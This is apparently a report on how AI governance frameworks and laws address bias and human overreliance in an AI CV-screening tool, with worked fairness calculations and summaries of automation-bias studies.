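| Question | NIST AI RMF 1.0, MEASURE 2.11 | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named and defined | Yes | Yes |
| Specific action | Yes | No |
| Way of measuring | Yes | No |
| Acceptance level, or duty to set one | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| Repeated in use and after changes | Yes, narrowly | Yes, narrowly |
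| Independent check | Yes | No |
| Force | Advisory or optional | Binding from December 2027 |

NIST covers bias better than attacks, although the subcategory itself states only that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". The definition comes from the AI RMF's main text, which lists "fair – with harmful bias managed" as a characteristic of trustworthy systems. Most of the rest comes from the Playbook, which suggests identifying the groups a system might harm, measuring the harm with a fairness metric, setting acceptable differences between groups, and deciding what to do if those are exceeded. It also suggests monitoring for bias in use and testing alongside periodic model updates. This narrowly meets the criterion for repetition, but an employer whose supplier updates the model could easily overlook it. As with attacks, the independent assessor comes from MEASURE 1.3.

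An employer that followed all of this would have a good bias check. But even the Playbook doesn't specify which metric to use, and the main text says organisations should apply human judgment to both metrics and thresholds. An employer could therefore try several metrics and report the one that makes its tool look best.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires suppliers to evaluate their training, validation and testing datasets against quality criteria, which include an appropriate examination for biases and measures to correct them (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). It covers biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This is clear enough for a yes on definition. But the article names no metric, so an "appropriate" examination could mean comparing error rates for twenty groups or reading a description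 of the dataset.

The Act's general rule that suppliers test against thresholds they have set in advance also applies to Article 10. But the Act covers bias only narrowly, because a supplier could set a threshold for its data, such as at least 10% of the test CVs coming from people with foreign degrees, without setting one for the tool's recommendations. A supplier that builds its tool on another company's language model also hasn't seen most of the text that model learned from, so it could examine its own datasets carefully and still sell a biased tool. The unfinished European standard on bias, prEN 18283, may close some of these gaps.

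### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Comparing results by ethnic group requires data on applicants' ethnicity. EU data-protection law treats ethnic origin, health, religion and a few other matters as special categories of personal data, which organisations are generally forbidden to process. The original AI Act made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (2025), how that exception fitted with data-protection law was still an open question.

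The EU AI Act's Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, governs the processing of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, so the employer doesn't have to wait for the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), suppliers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers such as the employer may do so when it is strictly necessary to detect bias that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The exception also covers systems that aren't high-risk.

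DLA Piper notes that an organisation must meet all the conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must not be enough to detect and correct the bias. The organisation must limit re-use of the personal data, protect it with state-of-the-art security, and delete it once the bias is corrected. The Commission had proposed that processing need only be "necessary". National Law Review reported that the EU's data-protection bodies urged lawmakers in January to keep the stricter test. The Council and Parliament kept it.

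Article 4a permits bias testing but, according to Cuatrecasas, expressly creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. An employer that never collects ethnicity data therefore breaks no duty under this article, but it won't find out whether its tool is rejecting people because of their ethnicity.

The employer should start by comparing results for men and women, and for people over and under 50, because sex and age are not special categories and the ordinary rules of data protection apply. It could collect ethnicity on a voluntary form and keep the answers from recruiters and the tool, but some applicants will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who do answer.

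### The specialist standards

Three other documents cover bias in more detail. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, describes the sources of bias and several ways to measure it, including comparisons of selection rates and error rates. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements to comply with.

ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias at each stage of a system's life. It covers machine learning that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number, so it applies to a tool that sorts CVs into "advance" and "reject". Much of the advice is for people who train models and will be more useful to the supplier than to the employer.

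IEEE 7003, which the engineering association IEEE published in early 2025, sets out a process for addressing bias. Organizations that follow it identify the people a system could affect, check how well the data represents them, and record their own decisions in a "bias profile" throughout the system's life. An employer could ask its supplier for this profile, because it should show which groups the supplier considered and which it left out.

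The 2021 report is the best of the three for choosing a measure. None of them sets a numerical limit that would apply to a CV tool, so the employer has to set its own.

### The dispute over NIST's wording

The AI Action Plan's instruction to NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion is part of a wider policy. *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the administration scrapped more than 100 Education Department guidance documents in December 2026, including one on AI bias.

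Supporters of the change say a technical agency shouldn't promote a contested political programme. In their view, "diversity, equity and inclusion" leads developers to shape a system's answers towards a preferred social outcome, which is itself a form of bias. Many also object to judging employers by differences in group results, arguing that employers who fear such comparisons will start choosing people by race to balance their numbers. An executive order of April 2025 accordingly told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent.

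Critics answer that looking only for intent will miss most bias in AI, including bias from marking down applicants for career gaps. They also fear that organisations will take the deletions as a signal to stop testing, even where the law still forbids discrimination.

The two sides are partly arguing about different passages. In version 1.0, the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" describes the workforce that manages AI risk, in category GOVERN 3. GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 both recommend a demographically diverse team. The description of fairness mentions "equality and equity". MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory that calls for testing, contains none of these words. NIST could follow the instruction exactly without changing the testing subcategory. It could also go further and remove the fairness characteristic.

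This report does not establish which of these the draft SI RMF 2.0 does. MEASURE 2.11 probably still exists in some form, because the draft's structure is unchanged, but gHale's account of the draft doesn't mention fairness or bias. Anyone who relies on the scores above should compare the draft's list of trustworthiness characteristics, GOVERN 3 and MEASURE 2.11 with the old text. The later revision of the Playbook matters even more, because the Playbook contains NIST's metrics and its advice to set acceptable levels.

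### Comparing selection rates

The simplest measure of bias is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the most favoured group's rate. Suppose the tool advances 1,500 of 5,000 applicants in group A and 210 of 1,000 in group B. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70.

US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.80, as a sign that a selection method may be discriminating, and the tool's ratio is below that threshold. If group B had advanced at group A's rate, 300 people from group B would have advanced, 90 more than actually did. Chance is not a plausible explanation because, with this many applicants, it would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times.

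Now suppose the employer looks at a single vacancy, where the tool advanced 30 of 100 applicants in group A and 4 of 20 in group B. The ratio is 0.67, which looks worse. But if the tool had picked 34 of the 120 applicants at random, four or fewer would have come from group B about 27% of the time. Advancing one more applicant from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.83, which meets the guideline. The employer should therefore pool similar vacancies before calculating ratios, and report the number of applicants next to each ratio.

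Pooling results across jobs can mislead too. If group B applies mostly for the most competitive jobs, its overall rate will be low even if the tool treats both groups alike for every job. The employer should check whether the gap persists within each type of job.

The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above 0.80 doesn't make a tool lawful. With very large numbers of applicants, even a ratio of 0.90 can be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the employer should look for the cause.

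### Why measures of fairness conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job that requires a licence, and 500 from group A and 300 from group B are qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would advance exactly those people, and the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's would be 0.60. To reach 0.80 without turning away anyone qualified, the tool would have to advance 100 people from group B who don't have the licence.

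Real tools make mistakes, which adds another conflict. Suppose the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and wrongly advances 20% of the unqualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and advanced | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified but advanced | 100 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Qualified applicants missed | 20% | 20% |
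| Share of those advanced who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of advancing in either group, so the tool is fair by that measure but not by selection rates, which have a ratio of 0.76. Its recommendations are also less reliable for group B, where more than a third of the people it advances are unqualified. A recruiter who notices this might start to distrust every group B applicant the tool advances.

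No adjustment removes every difference. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the tool advances, and f the share of unqualified people it advances, then the share of those advanced who are qualified is

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

When t and f are the same for both groups and f is above zero, this share is higher for the group with the higher p. Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of this kind of conflict in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently reached a similar result. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain and the groups differ in p, someone has to choose which measure to equalise. NIST concedes that analysing such trade-offs doesn't show how to resolve them, and asks only that the choice be transparent and justifiable.

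For CV screening, the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects is probably the best main measure, because being wrongly rejected is the harm applicants suffer. The selection-rate ratio is much easier to calculate and works well as a warning. If the ratio is low, the employer should check whether the groups differ in qualifications or the tool is rejecting qualified applicants in one of them.

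To answer that, the employer could draw 200 CVs at random from each group and have two experienced recruiters judge them without seeing names or the tool's recommendations. Suppose they find 100 qualified applicants in group A, of whom the tool rejected 20, and 60 in group B, of whom it rejected 24. The tool rejected 20% of the qualified applicants in group A and 40% in group B. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Differences in qualifications can't explain it, because everyone counted was qualified.

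The weak point is the word "qualified". A licence is easy to check, but recruiters who think a good applicant has an unbroken career will reproduce the bias they are supposed to detect. Recruiters should work from written criteria based on what the job requires.

### Testing with matched CVs

A matched-CV test avoids this problem because nobody has to decide who is qualified. The tester makes two copies of a CV that differ only in a detail such as the name, and checks whether the tool treats them differently. Economists have long tested human employers this way. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Those with typically White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

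Studies of language models have found racial bias in opposite directions. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description, and found that White-associated names were favoured in 85% of comparisons. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models that, like the employer's tool, read a CV and recommend whether to interview. Their paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reports that the models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

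These gaps appeared when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. With simpler prompts, the same models had shown little bias. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably help. Removing names wouldn't reliably help either, because the models could also infer race from applicants' colleges. Editing the models' internal representations of race and sex cut the gap to under 2.5% in every case, but this requires access to the models' internals.

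Suppliers have since replaced most of those models, so the figures don't describe a tool on sale today. The finding about realistic prompts is more likely to still hold. If a supplier finds no bias using a bare prompt, that is weak evidence, and the employer should test the tool with its own job descriptions and settings. The direction of the bias is also relevant to the dispute over NIST's wording, because people who worry that developers have biased models in favour of minorities need the same comparison between groups as people who worry about bias against minorities.

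Suppose the employer makes two versions of each of 400 old CVs, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B. The tool gives both versions the same recommendation in 376 cases. In 18 cases it advances only the group A version, and in 6 only the group B version. The net difference is 12 out of 400, or 3 percentage points. If names didn't matter, the 24 disagreements would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time, so the names probably matter. The employer should use many different names, because a single one may also suggest an age or class, and should run each version several times, as in the attack tests.

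The test also needs no sensitive data about real applicants. In the EU, Article 4a allows the use of such data only if synthetic data isn't enough, so an employer should run a matched-CV test before it asks anyone about ethnicity. But the test detects only the effect of what the tester changed. If the tool marks down career gaps, swapping a man's name for a woman's on the same CV won't reveal this bias, since both versions have the same gap. Finding it requires results for real applicants, and this need would be the employer's best argument that processing their data is strictly necessary.

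### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to measure this kind of bias. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

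The law is much more specific than Article 10, since it requires a particular measure and an outside audit. But it sets no limit for that measure and doesn't require employers to set one. The hypothetical employer could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might then cite the figure in a discrimination claim under other laws. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't measure how many qualified people the tool misses.

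Few employers appear to have complied. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached from other factors. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt, or uses no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

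The hypothetical employer could claim the exemption by saying that its recruiters make the final decision. Whether that is true depends on how often they depart from the recommendation, which the law doesn't require anyone to track.

Enforcement has been weak as well. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. A low number is to be expected, because applicants who get no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was involved, and the city's telephone helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls on the subject. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

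The law's record gives reason to doubt that publishing a number changes much by itself. It doesn't show that audits are useless, because so few employers published one. A better law would require every employer that uses a hiring tool to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it is exempt, so that filing nothing would clearly break the law.

### Setting a limit and acting on it

The employer can set the missing limit itself. It might decide in advance to investigate any selection-rate ratio that is below 0.80, or that is lower than expected by more than chance can explain. It might also plan to suspend the tool for a type of job if the tool misses qualified people in one group at a rate more than 10 percentage points above another group's. If the tool misses about 20% of qualified people, measuring that gap to within 10 points either way takes about 125 qualified applicants in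 each group. Recruiters would have to read more than 400 CVs to find that many in group B, where 30% are qualified.

When the tool fails, the employer should look for the cause before changing any numbers. It can compare wrongly rejected CVs with similar ones that advanced, guess what made the difference, and test the guess with matched CVs, for instance by filling in a career gap and running the CV again. If the gap caused the rejection and the job doesn't require an unbroken career, the supplier should stop the tool from counting gaps.

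Setting a lower cut-off score for the disadvantaged group is quicker but legally risky. Since 1991, US law has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, and EU law allows preferential treatment only within narrow limits. A lower cut-off for one group would also leave the tool's penalty for career gaps in place, so a man who had taken time off to care for a parent would still lose his interview.

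## Overreliance: what the frameworks ask for, and how large the problem is

Several of the safeguards against attacks and bias, such as sending suspicious CVs to a recruiter, work only if recruiters notice when the tool is wrong and overrule it.

### Reliance, trust and automation bias

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a review of research from several fields, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling. They add that people rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. A recruiter who distrusts the CV tool but has 60 CVs to clear by Friday may accept every recommendation, while a colleague who trusts it still reads each CV. An employer that measured overreliance by asking recruiters how much they trust the tool would wrongly conclude that the colleague relies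 on it more.

Automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list others, including confident wording, screens that make it easier to accept the system's output than to check it, organisations that treat the system as an authority, and tasks that demand more attention than people have. The employer needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. A course on automation bias won't do much for recruiters who don't have time to read the CVs.

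Most reliance is justified, because most recommendations are right. Accepting a wrong one can be justified too, as with the forged certificate. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a broader definition for open-ended tasks, under which people overrely if they rely on a language model and don't get the outcome they wanted. That may be the best available definition for career advice, where nobody can prove an answer right or wrong. But in CV screening, it would count recruiters as overreliant even when they had no way of catching the error.

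People can also rely too little on AI, by rejecting correct advice. The employer could end overreliance by telling recruiters to ignore the tool, but the recruiters would then make mistakes that it would have prevented. Any target for reducing overreliance therefore needs to be paired with a check on underreliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, which happens in a particular decision, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting a system replace one's own judgment. The habit can erode skills. A recruiter who hasn't judged a CV unaided in two years may no longer be able to tell when the tool is wrong.

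### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool leaves out

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. They commit an error of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

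A recruiter commits an error of commission by following the tool's advice to reject an applicant whose CV plainly states the required five years' experience. If the tool also lists each applicant's qualifications but leaves out a language certificate on page three of the CV, a recruiter who works only from the list will miss it, which is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because a log of the tool's output doesn't show what the tool left out.

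Omission may also be the more dangerous of the two. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers looked at breast X-rays without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Where the tool had marked something harmless, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of cases compared with 21% without it.

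The readers could apparently dismiss a false alarm, but they often missed cancers that the tool hadn't marked. The study had only 14 cases of each kind of AI error, and it doesn't establish why readers missed more, since their eye movements changed only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second. If the same pattern holds for CVs, recruiters will overturn a rejection more often when the tool gives a visibly bad reason than when it leaves the applicant's best qualification off the list.

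### What the frameworks ask for

None of the four main documents requires anyone to measure reliance. The coverage test gives these results:

| Question | AI Act, Article 14 | NIST AI RMF 1.0 and Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | OCC framework (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named and defined | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Specific action | No | Yes, narrowly | No | No |
| Way of measuring | No | Yes, narrowly | No | No |
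| Acceptance level, or duty to set one | Yes, narrowly | No | No | No |
| Repeated in use and after changes | Yes, narrowly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent check | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Force | Binding from December 2027 | Advisory or optional | Binding on certificate holders | Not binding on banks |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. It names automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The supplier must enable overseers to stay aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, and disregard or override its output.

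Awareness is a weak aim, because a recruiter could read a paragraph about automation bias in the supplier's manual, agree with it and still accept every recommendation. For most uses of remote biometric identification, the article requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That is its most specific instruction, and there is no equivalent for recruitment.

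The Act's text doesn't require suppliers to test whether people can oversee a tool effectively. The word "effectively" arguably implies such a test, since a supplier can hardly know that people can do this unless it has watched some of them try. A regulator might well take this view, but a supplier that assesses itself will probably prefer the easier reading. The Act's general rule about setting thresholds in advance doesn't help much, because a supplier could choose a threshold for how many clicks it takes to override a recommendation.

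NIST's Generative AI Profile deals with overreliance under "human-AI configuration", a risk area that also includes automation bias, aversion to algorithms and emotional attachment to chatbots. The Profile suggests involving end users in tests and tracking how people and the system perform together, which is just specific enough to count as coverage. The AI RMF itself addresses roles in overseeing AI (GOVERN 3.2), operator proficiency (MAP 3.4) and oversight processes (MAP 3.5). In the main text, NIST adds that measures of accuracy should consider "human-AI teaming".

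The Playbook comes closest to naming a measure of overreliance. Under the subcategory on transparency and accountability, it suggests keeping statistics on how often users override the system. These statistics are easy to collect, but they don't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two recruiters each see 600 recommendations, 30 of them wrong. If one overrides exactly those 30, and the other overrides 30 correct ones and accepts all the wrong ones, both have an override rate of 5%.

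ISO/IEC 42001 has guidance on human oversight, such as having reviewers with the authority to override an AI system's decisions, but it doesn't define overreliance or include a way to detect it. Its two yes answers are based on its general rules on audits and repeated risk assessment, as they were for attacks. ISO and IEC have also been developing a document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, but it is guidance, so it wouldn't oblige a certified organisation to measure anything.

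### The bank examiners' framework

The OCC wrote its November 2026 framework for its own examiners. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the framework sets no enforceable standards. Banks could therefore ignore it, but few would, because their examiners use it.

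Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's component on human oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A bank may choose the level of human involvement according to the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how easily the bank could reverse an action, and the number of cases.

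The phrase "practical ability" is useful because a recruiter can have full authority to overrule the CV tool but little chance to do so if she gets 40 seconds per CV. But Morrison Foerster mentions no definition or measure of overreliance, and no limit on it, in its account of the oversight and monitoring components. The provisional noes in the table rest on that account. The two yeses come from provisions for monitoring systems in use and reassessing them after material changes, and from a component on internal audit and independent challenge.

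The document itself contains an example of the problem. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of SI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Disclosure is better than silence, but readers can't tell from the footnote how many errors the reviewer corrected or how many remain.

Some financial regulators now doubt that requiring a human in the loop is the right approach. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important. Accountability gives a firm a reason to care about errors, but the firm would still have to find out how many its staff let through.

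### A risk that lost its own entry

OWASP gave overreliance its own entry, number nine of ten, in the 2023 edition of its list of risks for language models. In the 2025 edition, the ninth entry is "Misinformation", which includes overreliance as something that makes false output more harmful.

This makes some sense, because without false output there would be nothing to overrely on. But the two need different tests and usually different people to fix them. A developer can reduce misinformation by improving the model without meeting a user. If the CV tool's error rate fell from 5% to 2%, 240 applicants a year would still get a wrong recommendation, and recruiters who had grown used to a better tool might catch fewer of these errors. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that as AI systems improve, their remaining errors will become more convincing and harder to detect.

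The frameworks' lack of measures is partly excusable, because most methods of measuring reliance come from experiments in which a system gives one answer and a person accepts or rejects it. But people often use language models in long conversations, where an answer can be partly right and an early suggestion can shape everything that follows. An employer whose managers draft job advertisements with a chatbot would struggle to identify when the managers relied on it.

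The older methods still work for the CV tool, because it recommends "advance" or "reject" and the recruiter either accepts the recommendation or doesn't. A framework could tell each user to choose a measure suited to the task and to record the result, so it doesn't have to choose one metric for every use.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment in this field, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 X-rays were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

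| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These gaps are very large, but they overstate the harm done by wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers didn't test the radiologists without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40, so only 40 points of the 60-point gap would be harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

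*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study from 2025, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI tool's findings. The inexperienced readers rated scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience protected them completely here but only partly in the mammography study. With so few readers in each group, differences between individual readers could easily explain why the two studies' results differ.

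Language models produce explanations as well as ratings, which may make wrong advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

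The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The loss in the cases with errors may have been about twice as large. The training evidently didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice, but without an untrained group we can't tell whether it helped. The gap also has the same weakness as those in the mammography study, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

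### When relying on the system pays

In a more recent experiment, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered each question on their own. They then saw the answer and cited sources of a system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

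Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of those 23, 17 came from the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA wrong. In the other 31 of the 48, the physicians kept their right answer.

The citations seem to have made much of the difference. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have been more likely to think its sources supported it, so the citations may explain less of the gap than they appear to.

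This finding points to a drawback of one defence against hidden text, which is to make the CV tool quote the line that supports each qualification it lists. The tool then can't easily credit an applicant with a degree she doesn't have, but the quotations also make the whole recommendation look well founded. A recruiter might accept "reject" because every quoted line is accurate, even though the tool missed the most important line.

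### Experiments outside medicine

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles, most with an obvious but wrong answer. Some people could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. This comparison does have a baseline without AI, so the 15 points are a real loss. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors, which suggests recruiters' confidence would be a poor guide to whether they had caught the tool's mistakes.

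The same figures show why an organisation can overlook the problem. If people responded in the same way to an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would gain about 23 points on average (0.95 × 25 − 0.05 × 15). Managers who looked only at average accuracy would see a large improvement and miss the losses, which would all fall on the one case in twenty where the assistant was wrong. In recruitment, each of those cases is an applicant.

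The experiment closest to the employer's situation is in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), where 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured it, in up to 90% of cases.

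The participants were not recruiters filling their own vacancies, and professionals might do better. But the result is a reason to doubt that recruiters will correct a biased tool. The researchers had matched the CVs for quality, so almost no individual choice could be shown to be wrong.

The employer can't take its own rate of overreliance from any of these studies, because the rate can vary widely even within one study. In the CORA experiment, physicians abandoned correct answers in 8% or 65% of cases, depending on how they judged the citations. If recruiters followed the tool's 600 wrong recommendations a year at those rates, about 50 or 390 applicants a year would get a wrong decision.

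Errors were also far more common in the experiments than the one in twenty the employer expects from its CV tool. Three in ten of the later mammography suggestions were wrong, as were half of the altered set in the Pakistani trial. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so the employer's recruiters might do worse than the experiments suggest, although they also know their jobs better than people solving puzzles in a study know the puzzles.

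### Cases from practice

Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of overreliance come from courts. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023), who submitted a brief containing six court decisions that a language model had invented. The judge fined them $5,000. This was overreliance because the lawyers could have discovered the error by looking up the decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of similar cases from around the world, had recorded more than 500 by late 2025.

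Consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The firm had used a language model for part of the work. Neither its staff nor the department that published the report had caught the errors before Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed them.

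Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overreliance across 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. They had three language models label each report and counted it as overreliance only if all three gave it that label. The number of such reports grew as AI spread, and they remained a sizeable share of the total over the decade to 2025. Because the database covers only reported incidents, these results don't show how often people who use AI overrely on it.

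Calculating a rate of overreliance requires knowing both how often people rely on AI and how often they do so wrongly. Suppose courts caught 500 filings with invented citations in a year. The rate would be 1% if lawyers had filed 50,000 documents written with AI that year, but 0.01% if they had filed five million. Nobody has counted how many such documents lawyers file. A rising number of cases could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges have started to check.

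The number of cases caught also depends on who has a reason to check. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up citations, and an invented one is easy to prove. When an AI-written argument misreads a real decision, overreliance is much harder to prove, so such cases seldom enter a database. Recruitment has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer, so the employer's count of known cases could stay at zero even if its recruiters accepted every recommendation.

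## Measures of reliance and how to calculate them

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and counted more than ten measures of behaviour, in addition to questionnaires. The same people can look careful on one measure and careless on another, so calculating them all from the same data helps.

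Suppose the employer gives each of its 20 recruiters 40 past CVs for which it knows the right decision. The recruiter reads each CV, answers "advance" or "reject", sees the tool's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Of the 800 recommendations, 200 are wrong. Nobody changes an answer that matches the tool's recommendation.

| Tool's advice | Recruiter's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
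|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong | Right | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All | | 668 | 132 | 800 |

### Trust questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". It takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to know the right decisions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version that researchers have validated for current AI. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, so the scales seem to measure trust.

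However, trust is only loosely related to what people do. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, found that differences in trust explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system's advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

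A questionnaire is more useful for explaining behaviour the employer has already measured another way. For instance, people in the fact-checking experiment who trusted the system less used the underlying evidence more. If recruiters rarely open the CV, their trust scores might help the employer tell whether they think checking is unnecessary or lack the time.

### Agreement and switching

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the number of final decisions that match the system's advice, divided by the total number of decisions. In the example, the recruiters' final decisions match the tool's advice in 672 of 800 cases, or 84%. The employer can get this figure from the tool's log without knowing which recommendations were right.

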